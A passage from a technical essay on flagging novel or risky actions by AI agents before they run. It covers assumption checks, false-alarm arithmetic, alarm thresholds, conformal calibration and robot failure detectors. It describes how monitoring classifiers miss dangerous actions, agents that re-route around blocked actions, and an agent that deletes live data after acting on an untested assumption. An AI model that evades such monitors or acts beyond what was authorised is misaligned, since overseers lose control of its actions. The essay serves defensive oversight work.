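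Without this help, the agents often noticed that something was wrong. GPT-5.5 recognised the change in 80.6% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%. But GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of runs and successfully changed its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. GPT-5.5 also labelled the runs, including its own, so small differences between the models mean little, but the gaps in identifying the cause and changing strategy are large enough to take seriously.

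GPT-5.5 also ran with high reasoning effort, while Grok-4.20 ran without extended reasoning. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's success on altered tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%, so this difference may explain part of the gap. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without extended reasoning and did almost as well as GPT-5.5.

Some changes produced no error message. In one task, the agent had to count the log lines containing "ERROR", "WARNING" or "INFO". AGNI stored the same text in a different encoding, which put a zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search found nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 treated the zero counts as suspicious but repeated the search and reported that the words were absent. In another, GPT-5.4-mini looked at the raw bytes, identified the encoding and got the right counts.

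Deletion A would also be silent, because the command would finish normally. The agent in the log task could still correct its count by checking again, but an agent that checked deletion A after running it would find the live data gone.

### Can training help?

Singh and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning. Each training set had 8,000 tasks. One set had only original tasks, and the others were half original and half altered. The table gives success rates on held-out tasks from Endless Terminals.

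| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Half altered, from different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| Half altered, from the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| As above, and the agent labels each action's purpose | 64.3% | 37.9% |

Ordinary training raised success on the original tasks by about 21 points but on the altered ones by only four. An agent can therefore build a much better record on its usual work while remaining nearly as likely to fail when an assumption no longer holds. Training on altered tasks helped far more, but the gains carried over only weakly to TB-Lite, where the model's success on altered tasks rose from 2.7% to 5.0% at best.

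In the last row, the agent had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. The researchers then rewarded some of these behaviours directly. One reward raised the share of runs in which the agent verified its work after the final change from 49.4% to 87.3%, but success on altered tasks stayed at 38%. With another reward, which encouraged new fixes after a failure, the agent diagnosed or revised much more often, but more of its commands failed and its success fell to 25.1%. More checking steps in a log are therefore weak evidence that an agent is checking the right things.

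Singh and colleagues limit their claims to recovery from single, curated changes in terminal tasks. They have not shown how agents cope with several changes at once, very long tasks or open-ended deployment. They also acknowledge that using a language model to build and judge the tasks may introduce biases. The training results come from a few small models.

### Checking the assumptions before acting

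AGNI breaks assumptions to test an agent, but an operator can also use a list of such assumptions to decide whether past successes support a proposed action.

1. **List the assumptions.** For each kind of action in the record, write down what the successes depended on. A model can draft the list from the logged runs, using AGNI's four types as prompts and citing the evidence for each entry. Comparing successes with failures may reveal more.
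2. **Test each one cheaply.** Use commands that only read, and run them just before the action, since someone could add a link between an early check and the deletion.
3. **Count every assumption that fails or remains untested as novelty.** An untested assumption shouldn't count as satisfied merely because it held last time.

The table applies this to the two deletions. Suppose the check for a spare copy is too slow to run on the production server.

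| Assumption behind the old deletions | Cheap test | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backup has expired | Read its date | Holds | Holds |
| The folder has no link to live data | List the links | Fails | Holds |
| No customer depends on the server | Look it up in the inventory | Fails | Holds |
| The deletion removes only the named folder | Do a dry run | Fails | Holds |
| The company could restore the contents | Restore one file from a copy | Untested | Holds |

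If $F$ is the number of failed assumptions and $U$ the number untested, the novelty score is

$$N = F + U$$

A scores 4 and B scores 0, so this score ranks them correctly. It should not be divided by the length of the list, because averaging would hide a critical failure, as it does in a similarity score.

The count is still crude. The first three failures in A partly describe the same problem, so a score of 4 doesn't mean that A is four times as novel as an action with one failure. Showing the reviewer which assumptions failed is more useful than showing the score. As *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) points out in a discussion of autonomous systems, breaking an assumption may only change the odds of success without ruling it out. For example, if the old deletions all ran at night and the new one would run at noon, the operator might accept a slower server.

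This check compares actions by what they lead to instead of how they look, as the bisimulation metrics described earlier do. But it doesn't need a full model of rewards and transitions, and listing the links in one folder takes seconds.

Some agent memories already include part of this procedure. *EmbodiExp* (2026), a memory system for agents that act in physical settings, stores the conditions required for each past experience to apply. It finds the three experiences most similar to the current step, then checks their conditions against what the agent can observe. The agent uses the most similar experience whose conditions hold, or none if no experience qualifies. Similarity narrows the search, but the conditions determine whether the agent relies on an experience. In a simulation, an agent with no applicable experience can carry on without guidance, but an operator would want such an agent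 to ask before deleting anything.

*COUNTERMEM* (2026) tested stored conditions with "look-alike" tasks, which resemble an old task but change the condition that made a past correction right. Its memory system succeeded more often on these tasks than a competing one. It also did better in the original environment, although it found guidance less often (76.9% vs. 82.4% of the time). A separate test that removed the conditions from memory supported the idea that they help avoid wrong corrections. Even with the conditions, the score fell from 67.4 in the original environment to 52.6 in a new one.

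Software should run the checks wherever possible, because agents often skip them. *ACCORD* (2026) examined 30 failures on simulated household tasks and 30 on simulated tasks in everyday apps. The agent had acted before obtaining information it needed in 8 of the household failures and 11 of the app failures. A typical mistake was to find the right document and then assume its format without opening it. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar failure on a task where users wanted captions on something they were watching. Most agents turned captions on in the phone's settings without checking which device was playing. The better runs differed from the others by making a single call to check.

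### The assumption nobody listed

This comparison can fail because the decisive assumption is often one that nobody thought to list. If the list for the old deletions leaves out links, and the engineers also forget the dry run, A may pass every remaining test that concerns the folder. The table above includes the link because we already know how A goes wrong. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* says that capturing and validating every assumption in a decision-making system is usually very difficult. It proposes using a model of the decision process to analyse what the assumptions lead to in combination, instead of checking them one by one. This avoids the need for a complete list, but the model can leave out links too.

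A language model can still miss assumptions. AGNI is good evidence that a model can find real ones, because it keeps only those that pass a practical test, in which the old solution fails when the assumption fails. But this test doesn't measure how many assumptions the model overlooked. The model also works from logged runs, so if no run ever displayed a folder's links, the log contains no evidence of them.

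An operator can get a rough idea of how much is missing by having two models write lists separately. Suppose the first finds 12 assumptions and the second finds 10, with 8 on both lists. The second model found 8 of the first model's 12, or two-thirds. If it finds two-thirds of all assumptions, there are about

$$\frac{12 \times 10}{8} = 15$$

in total. Together the models found 14, which leaves about one missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in this way, by catching and marking some animals and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the two catches are independent, and two language models will probably overlook many of the same things, so the true number missing is likely to be higher.

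The objection is weaker than it appears, because accidents also happen when people know about an assumption and don't test it again. The Ariane engineers knew about the danger from horizontal velocity but didn't repeat their check for the new rocket. If the PocketOS agent's own account is right, it too was aware of the decisive assumption and never tested it.

The best protection against assumptions nobody has identified is to treat anything that never varied in the record as a possible assumption. All 118 successful deletions were on the test server, so "runs on the test server" goes on the list even if nobody can explain why it matters. A then fails a check even if nobody knows about the link. The rule can't help with a condition that the log doesn't record, such as a job that happened to be switched off during every past deletion.

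The rule also flags B, because every old deletion used the usual command. The operator can test whether the command matters by running the script on a copy of the test server and comparing what it deletes with what the usual command deletes. If the results match, the operator can remove the choice of command from the list. Removing "runs on the test server" would require a similar trial on a copy of the production server with its links intact, and A would fail that trial.

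## False novelty, thresholds and the cost of alarms

If deletion B is flagged as new, a reviewer reads the script, sees that it removes an expired test folder, and approves it. The flag does no damage by itself, but every needless alarm takes time, and after enough of them the reviewer may approve deletion A just as quickly.

### Where false novelty comes from

B looks new because someone worded the request differently and the agent used a script. Renaming a tool has the same effect. If engineers change "delete_folder" to "remove_folder", every later deletion uses a tool that is missing from the record. Giving each tool a permanent identifier avoids this, as long as somebody checks that the renamed tool still does the same thing. Irrelevant background, such as a timestamp, a request number or an extra file in a directory listing, can also make a familiar action look new.

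Sometimes a routine action looks novel because the record has changed. If a new model starts with an empty record, its first routine deletion has no earlier action to match, even if rerunning the old tasks would show that the new model behaves like the old one.

A long description can make routine actions look new even when nothing has changed. Suppose the log holds 100 unrelated measurements for each of the 118 successful deletions. For any one measurement, the next routine deletion has a 2 in 119 chance of setting a new minimum or maximum, because it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance that at least one measurement falls outside its old range is

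$$1 - \left(\frac{117}{119}\right)^{100} \approx 82\%$$

With 20 measurements it would be 29%, and with 300 it would be over 99%.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use a stricter definition of "inside the old range". A new case counts as inside only if it lies in the *convex hull* of the old ones, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. They cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball with $d$ dimensions. When $d$ is large, a new point will almost certainly fall outside the hull unless the number of old points exceeds about

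$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

For $d = 100$, that is about 11 trillion points.

Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues embedded ImageNet pictures with a pretrained network and kept a random subset of each embedding's 512 numbers. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test pictures fell inside the hull of about a million training pictures. The share dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. An agent's record of 500 actions is 2,000 times smaller, so practically every embedded action will lie outside the record's hull.

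Being outside the training hull is also a poor predictor of failure. Balestriero and colleagues point out that image classifiers do very well on test pictures even though nearly all of them are outside it. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test pictures fall outside the hull, but only to a limited extent. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that stable predictions outside the training range are possible for certain functions with very many inputs.

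An operator should ask how far an action lies from the record compared with routine actions, rather than whether it lies outside the record's range. A range check is still useful for a few measurements known to matter, such as Ariane 5's horizontal velocity.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the company now runs many copies of the operations agent, which together take 10,000 actions a day. Ten of these are new in a way that matters. A detector flags 95% of the ten and 5% of the rest, so the expected number of alarms is

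$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 9{,}990 = 9.5 + 499.5 = 509$$

Fewer than 2% of the alarms are correct, even though the detector seems accurate. Its AUROC is 0.99 if its scores for routine actions and for important new actions follow normal distributions with equal variance.

In general, let $\pi$ be the share of actions that are new in a way that matters, $d$ the share of those that the detector flags, and $f$ the share of other actions that it flags. The share of alarms that are right is

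$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

When $\pi$ is small, the share of alarms that are correct depends almost entirely on $f$. Even if a detector caught all ten important actions, only 2.0% of its alarms would be correct. Keeping $d$ at 95% and cutting $f$ from 5% to 0.1% would raise that share to 49%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for computer network break-ins. In his example, a network produces 1,000,000 log records a day, and there are two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, about a third of its alarms are false when the false-alarm rate is 1 in 100,000, and 98% are false when the rate is 1 in 1,000.

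Axelsson also looked at research on people who monitor power stations, mills and ships. It suggested to him that most operators would have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false. He acknowledged that nobody had run such experiments for intrusion detection.

A second check on flagged actions can remove many false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions so that the user isn't asked about each one. The classifier judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. It doesn't measure novelty, but the same arithmetic applies to false alarms from a novelty detector.

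The first stage is a quick filter that errs towards blocking. It flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second stage reasons about the actions the first stage flags. With both stages, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones.

If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the first stage alone would raise about 860 alarms, of which 1% would be right. Both stages together would raise about 48, of which 17% would be right. The miss rates come from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate for both stages together could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

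False alarms also cause less disruption in this system because they rarely reach a person. The agent learns that the classifier has blocked its action and usually finds another way to do the task. Anthropic brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Similarly, after an alarm about the operations agent, software could run the assumption checks described earlier and call a person only if a check failed.

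### Do people read the requests?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. An earlier post by the company gave 93%. These figures don't prove that people are careless, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them.

An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

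Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. This fits *approval fatigue*, in which people stop reading requests because they get so many. However, testers who saw many requests may have differed from the others in some other way, such as by working faster.

The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not harm their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own data. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its classifier beats manual review. Even so, 13.6% is so low that an operator shouldn't assume a person will catch A just because the system prompts them.

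According to Anthropic, 62% of users have avoided permission requests by using the mode that skips permission checks or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

People pay more attention to some questions than others. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may be doing so because they prefer another approach, not because they see a danger, but they are at least reading the plans. A plan also shows what a series of commands is meant to achieve, which is hard to see from one command at a time. This is another reason to show the reviewer how A differs from the old deletions.

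### A threshold from a budget of interruptions

The simplest way to set a threshold is to start from the number of alarms people can review. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and reviewers have time for 50 alarms, the operator sets the threshold so that 0.5% of recent actions score above it. ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds this way.

This makes the workload predictable as long as the agent's work stays the same, but the number of alarms is unrelated to the number of important new actions. On a day with none, the reviewers still get about 50 alarms. If the agent moves to production and 200 actions are new in a way that matters, a fixed threshold could produce far more alarms than the reviewers can handle. If software recalculates the threshold each day, the reviewers would still get 50 alarms, and at least 150 of the important new actions would go through without one.

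Researchers often set the threshold at a quantile without reference to any budget. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, describe the common practice of setting it so that a monitor accepts 95% of correct predictions. For an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, the equivalent rule would produce about 500 false alarms a day.

### A threshold from the costs of mistakes

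The operator can instead choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost. Let $c$ be the cost of a false alarm and $m$ the extra cost of missing an important new action compared with catching it. The operator should flag a score $s$ when

$$\frac{p(s \mid \text{new})}{p(s \mid \text{routine})} > \frac{c}{m} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

The left side is how much more common that score is among important new actions than among routine ones.

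If ten of 10,000 actions are important and new, $(1-\pi)/\pi$ is 999. Suppose a false alarm wastes 10 minutes and a miss loses two hours. A score is then worth flagging only if it is at least 83 times as common among the important new actions as among routine ones. If a miss loses 1,000 hours, that threshold falls to 0.17, so the operator should flag even some scores that are more typical of routine actions.

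The table applies this to the detector above, again assuming bell curves of equal width. It gives hours of work per day, assuming the reviewer is right about every alarm.

| Routine actions flagged | Important actions caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Cost if a miss takes 2 hours | Cost if a miss takes 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 of 10 | 500 | 2% | 84 | 583 |
| 1% | 8.3 of 10 | 100 | 8% | 20 | 1,694 |
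| 0.1% | 5.8 of 10 | 10 | 37% | 10 | 4,211 |

The best rule for raising an alarm is the strictest one when mistakes do little harm and the loosest when they do a lot. But this assumes a perfect reviewer, and that assumption matters a great deal. Suppose that with 500 false alarms a day, the reviewer stops only 13.6% of the bad actions that reach them, as the testers did. The loosest rule then stops 1.3 of the ten important actions instead of 9.5, and the time lost each day rises from 583 hours to about 8,800.

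The strictest rule sends the reviewer about 16 alarms a day. It would now cost less than the loosest rule if the reviewer stopped more than about a fifth of the bad actions it flagged. An operator who ignores reviewer fatigue could therefore choose the worst threshold in the table while trying to be careful.

This method also requires knowing what scores important new actions get, and the operator may have few or no examples of them. Dang and colleagues tested how much this matters for monitors that try to reject a classifier's wrong answers. They combined 24 monitors with nine *threats*, such as new classes, blurred pictures and adversarial attacks, and set each threshold using four different collections of examples.

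Thresholds worked best when the examples used to set them included the threat that the monitor would later encounter. Adding a mixture of other threats did not work as well. When the coming threat is unknown, Dang and colleagues recommend using only ordinary data, which still includes some of the classifier's mistakes.

Tuning the threshold for the wrong measure can also make it reject everything, as happened with F1 in 116 of the 864 combinations. This is less likely with the *geometric mean* of the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers accepted, because rejecting every picture makes the second share, and therefore the score, zero.

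### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* sets a limit on false alarms using only examples of routine successes. The operator keeps some successes out of the record and computes a novelty score for each, as if it were a new action. Keeping them out is essential, because otherwise each one's nearest neighbour would be itself, at a distance of zero. If there are $n$ of these calibration scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, a new action with score $s$ gets the value

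$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

where the symbol # means "the number of". Suppose there are 500 calibration scores and 12 are at least as high as the new one. Then

$$p = \frac{1+12}{501} \approx 2.6\%$$

The operator chooses a false-alarm limit $\alpha$ and flags the action if $p \le \alpha$. This action triggers an alarm at a limit of 5% but not at 1%.

The method works because a routine action is equally likely to take any of the 501 places when we rank its score with the other 500. Its chance of being among the top 13 is therefore 13/501, or 2.6%, whatever the shape of the distribution. This isn't the chance that this action is routine, which also depends on the base rate.

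The size of the calibration set determines how low the operator can set the false-alarm limit. The smallest possible $p$ is $1/(n+1)$, so 500 scores can't support a limit below about 0.2%. A limit of 5% requires at least 19 scores. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses exactly 19 successful runs and a 5% limit for each task, so an alarm requires a score above all 19. To keep false alarms to about ten in 10,000 daily actions, the operator would need a limit of 0.1% and at least 999 scores.

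The method does not guarantee that it will catch important new actions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that, for robots, a guarantee about detecting failures would require failed runs as well as successful ones. Calibration also cannot correct a score that ranks actions in the wrong order. For example, if 300 of the 500 calibration actions have a wording distance of at least 0.1, A gets a $p$ of 60% and passes. If only four have a distance of at least 0.7, B gets a $p$ of 1% and triggers an alarm at the 5% limit.

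The limit on false alarms also depends on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the old and new scores is equally likely. Independent actions from one unchanging source satisfy this condition, but an agent's actions often won't:

- **The agent learns.** As it adds successes to its record, new actions tend to have closer neighbours than the calibration actions did. Their scores fall, and the old threshold flags too few of them.
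- **The world changes.** If engineers rename the folders on the test server, every routine deletion may score above the old threshold.
- **The actions come in batches.** Scores from one overnight loop over similar folders say little about the range of routine work.

Recalibrating the threshold on recent actions helps it adjust to harmless changes, but can also make a gradual drift towards production look normal. A person should therefore review a random sample of those actions before software uses them to set a new threshold.

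### Robot alarms calibrated on successes

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to detect when a robot is about to fail. Its system, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successes, because a robot can fail in too many ways to collect examples of them all.

The system first learns a score from successful demonstrations. Xu and colleagues compared several scores, including random network distillation, and a new one called logpZO performed best overall. It uses a network trained to turn familiar observations into random noise with a known distribution. If the network's output for a new observation has values too large for that distribution, the observation is probably unfamiliar.

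The system then sets a threshold for each moment $t$ of the task:

$$\text{threshold}_t = \mu_t + h\,s_t$$

The system divides the successful calibration runs into two groups. It uses the first group to compute the average score $\mu_t$ and a scale $s_t$ for deviations from that average. For each run in the second group, it finds the largest scaled deviation at any moment. It then sets $h$ so that 95% of these largest deviations fall below it.

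Using each run's largest deviation to set the threshold limits false alarms to 5% of successful runs. A 5% false-alarm rate at each step would be far too loose, because a run of 100 independent steps would have a 99% chance of at least one false alarm. An operator who checks every step of an agent's long task needs the same correction.

Xu and colleagues tested the system on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They measured *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed, so guessing gives 50%. The best-performing score in each case had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy an operator could expect, because the operator would have to choose a score in advance.

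The system can detect failures without examples of them, and on average its best scores raised the alarm before a successful run would have finished. But a balanced accuracy of 76% is far from reliable. A detector could reach it while missing 24% of failures and flagging 24% of successes.

The tests on real robots also produced clear cases of false novelty. In one, the towel started crumpled beside an unfamiliar spatula. In another, the robot had to clean up with a green towel after learning with white and grey ones. The robots still succeeded in 52% to 76% of these runs, depending on the task and the type of policy. But when the calibration runs came only from normal conditions, most of the scores raised too many alarms, and some flagged almost every run.

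Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. Calibrating on successes from the new conditions helped, but the operator would first have to let the robot produce them. Some of these calibration sets were also very small. One had 17 successes, of which 13 set the width of the band. By the formula for $p$, 13 scores can't support a limit below 1/14, about 7%.

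### What came after FAIL-Detect

A later system, described in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), also calibrates its threshold on successful runs to limit the chance of flagging a new successful run, so it also depends on exchangeability.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* that, for modern robot policies trained on many tasks, unfamiliar observations alone are not a reliable sign of failure. They instead measure how much a few versions of the policy disagree about what to do, and report that this detects failures with 8 percentage points higher overall accuracy than existing methods.

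This could reduce false novelty, since several versions of a policy may agree that a green towel works like a white one. But they may also all make the same mistake, as the four models did about deletion A.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) keeps the conformal threshold but adds extra runs, with reworded instructions or added objects irrelevant to the task, to the data used to train the detector and calibrate its threshold. The detector can then learn that such changes often don't matter. Unlike FAIL-Detect, SAFECAST learns its score from failures as well as successes.

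The extra runs improved F1 in all four test settings. On a real robot, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54 with one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 with another. But with the first policy, predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73. That strategy gets a high F1 when most runs fail, so this comparison is a poor measure of how well the detector separates good runs from bad. Still, the score of 0.54 is not evidence that the detector is ready to use.

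An operator could reword the requests for routine actions, change irrelevant details, and add the resulting examples to the calibration set. But this raises the threshold for every action, so it could also let through more actions that are new in important ways. It would be better to change how the score is computed so that irrelevant details don't affect it, because that would lower B's score without lowering A's.

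### Testing a measure with two sets of pairs

An operator can find out which mistakes a measure makes by building two sets of pairs, where each pair consists of a past success and a proposed action.

In the first set, the two actions in each pair look alike but differ in structure, as A and an old deletion do. The operator makes each pair by changing as little text as possible while breaking a condition that the past success depended on, much as AGNI does with its paired tasks. The measure should flag the proposed action in every pair, and its rate of false familiarity is the share of pairs where it doesn't.

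The second set contains pairs that look different but have the same structure, as B and an old deletion do. The operator can create these pairs by rewording the request, renaming the tool, using a script or adding irrelevant background. The measure should flag none of them, and the share it does flag is its rate of false novelty.

The operator should run both actions in each pair on a copy of the server to confirm that their effects differ or match. Otherwise, the labels would depend on someone's guess about which changes matter, and the test would repeat any mistake in that guess.

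A single AUROC can't replace these two rates. Suppose a test contains 100 new actions, of which 20 resemble A and 80 are obviously new, and 100 familiar actions, of which 20 resemble B and 80 are plain repeats. One measure's only error is ranking the A-like actions below every familiar action, and another's only error is ranking the B-like actions above every new action. Each misorders 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs of new and familiar actions, so both have an AUROC of 0.80.

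| | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A-like actions passed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| B-like actions flagged | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

These results use the best threshold for each measure. The first measure would let the agent destroy live data, while the second would only waste the reviewer's time.

An AUROC can also be high when a measure fails on both kinds of pair. Suppose a wording score gives 0.9 to the obviously new actions, 0.7 to the B-like ones, 0.1 to the A-like ones and 0.02 to the repeats. It ranks all 400 of the difficult comparisons, those between an A-like action and a B-like one, in the wrong order. Its AUROC is still 0.96 because it ranks the other 9,600 of the 10,000 comparisons correctly.

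The test should use more pairs when a miss would do more harm. A measure that flags the proposed action in all 20 pairs of the first kind could still have a true miss rate of up to 14% on such pairs, by the bound used earlier for clean runs.
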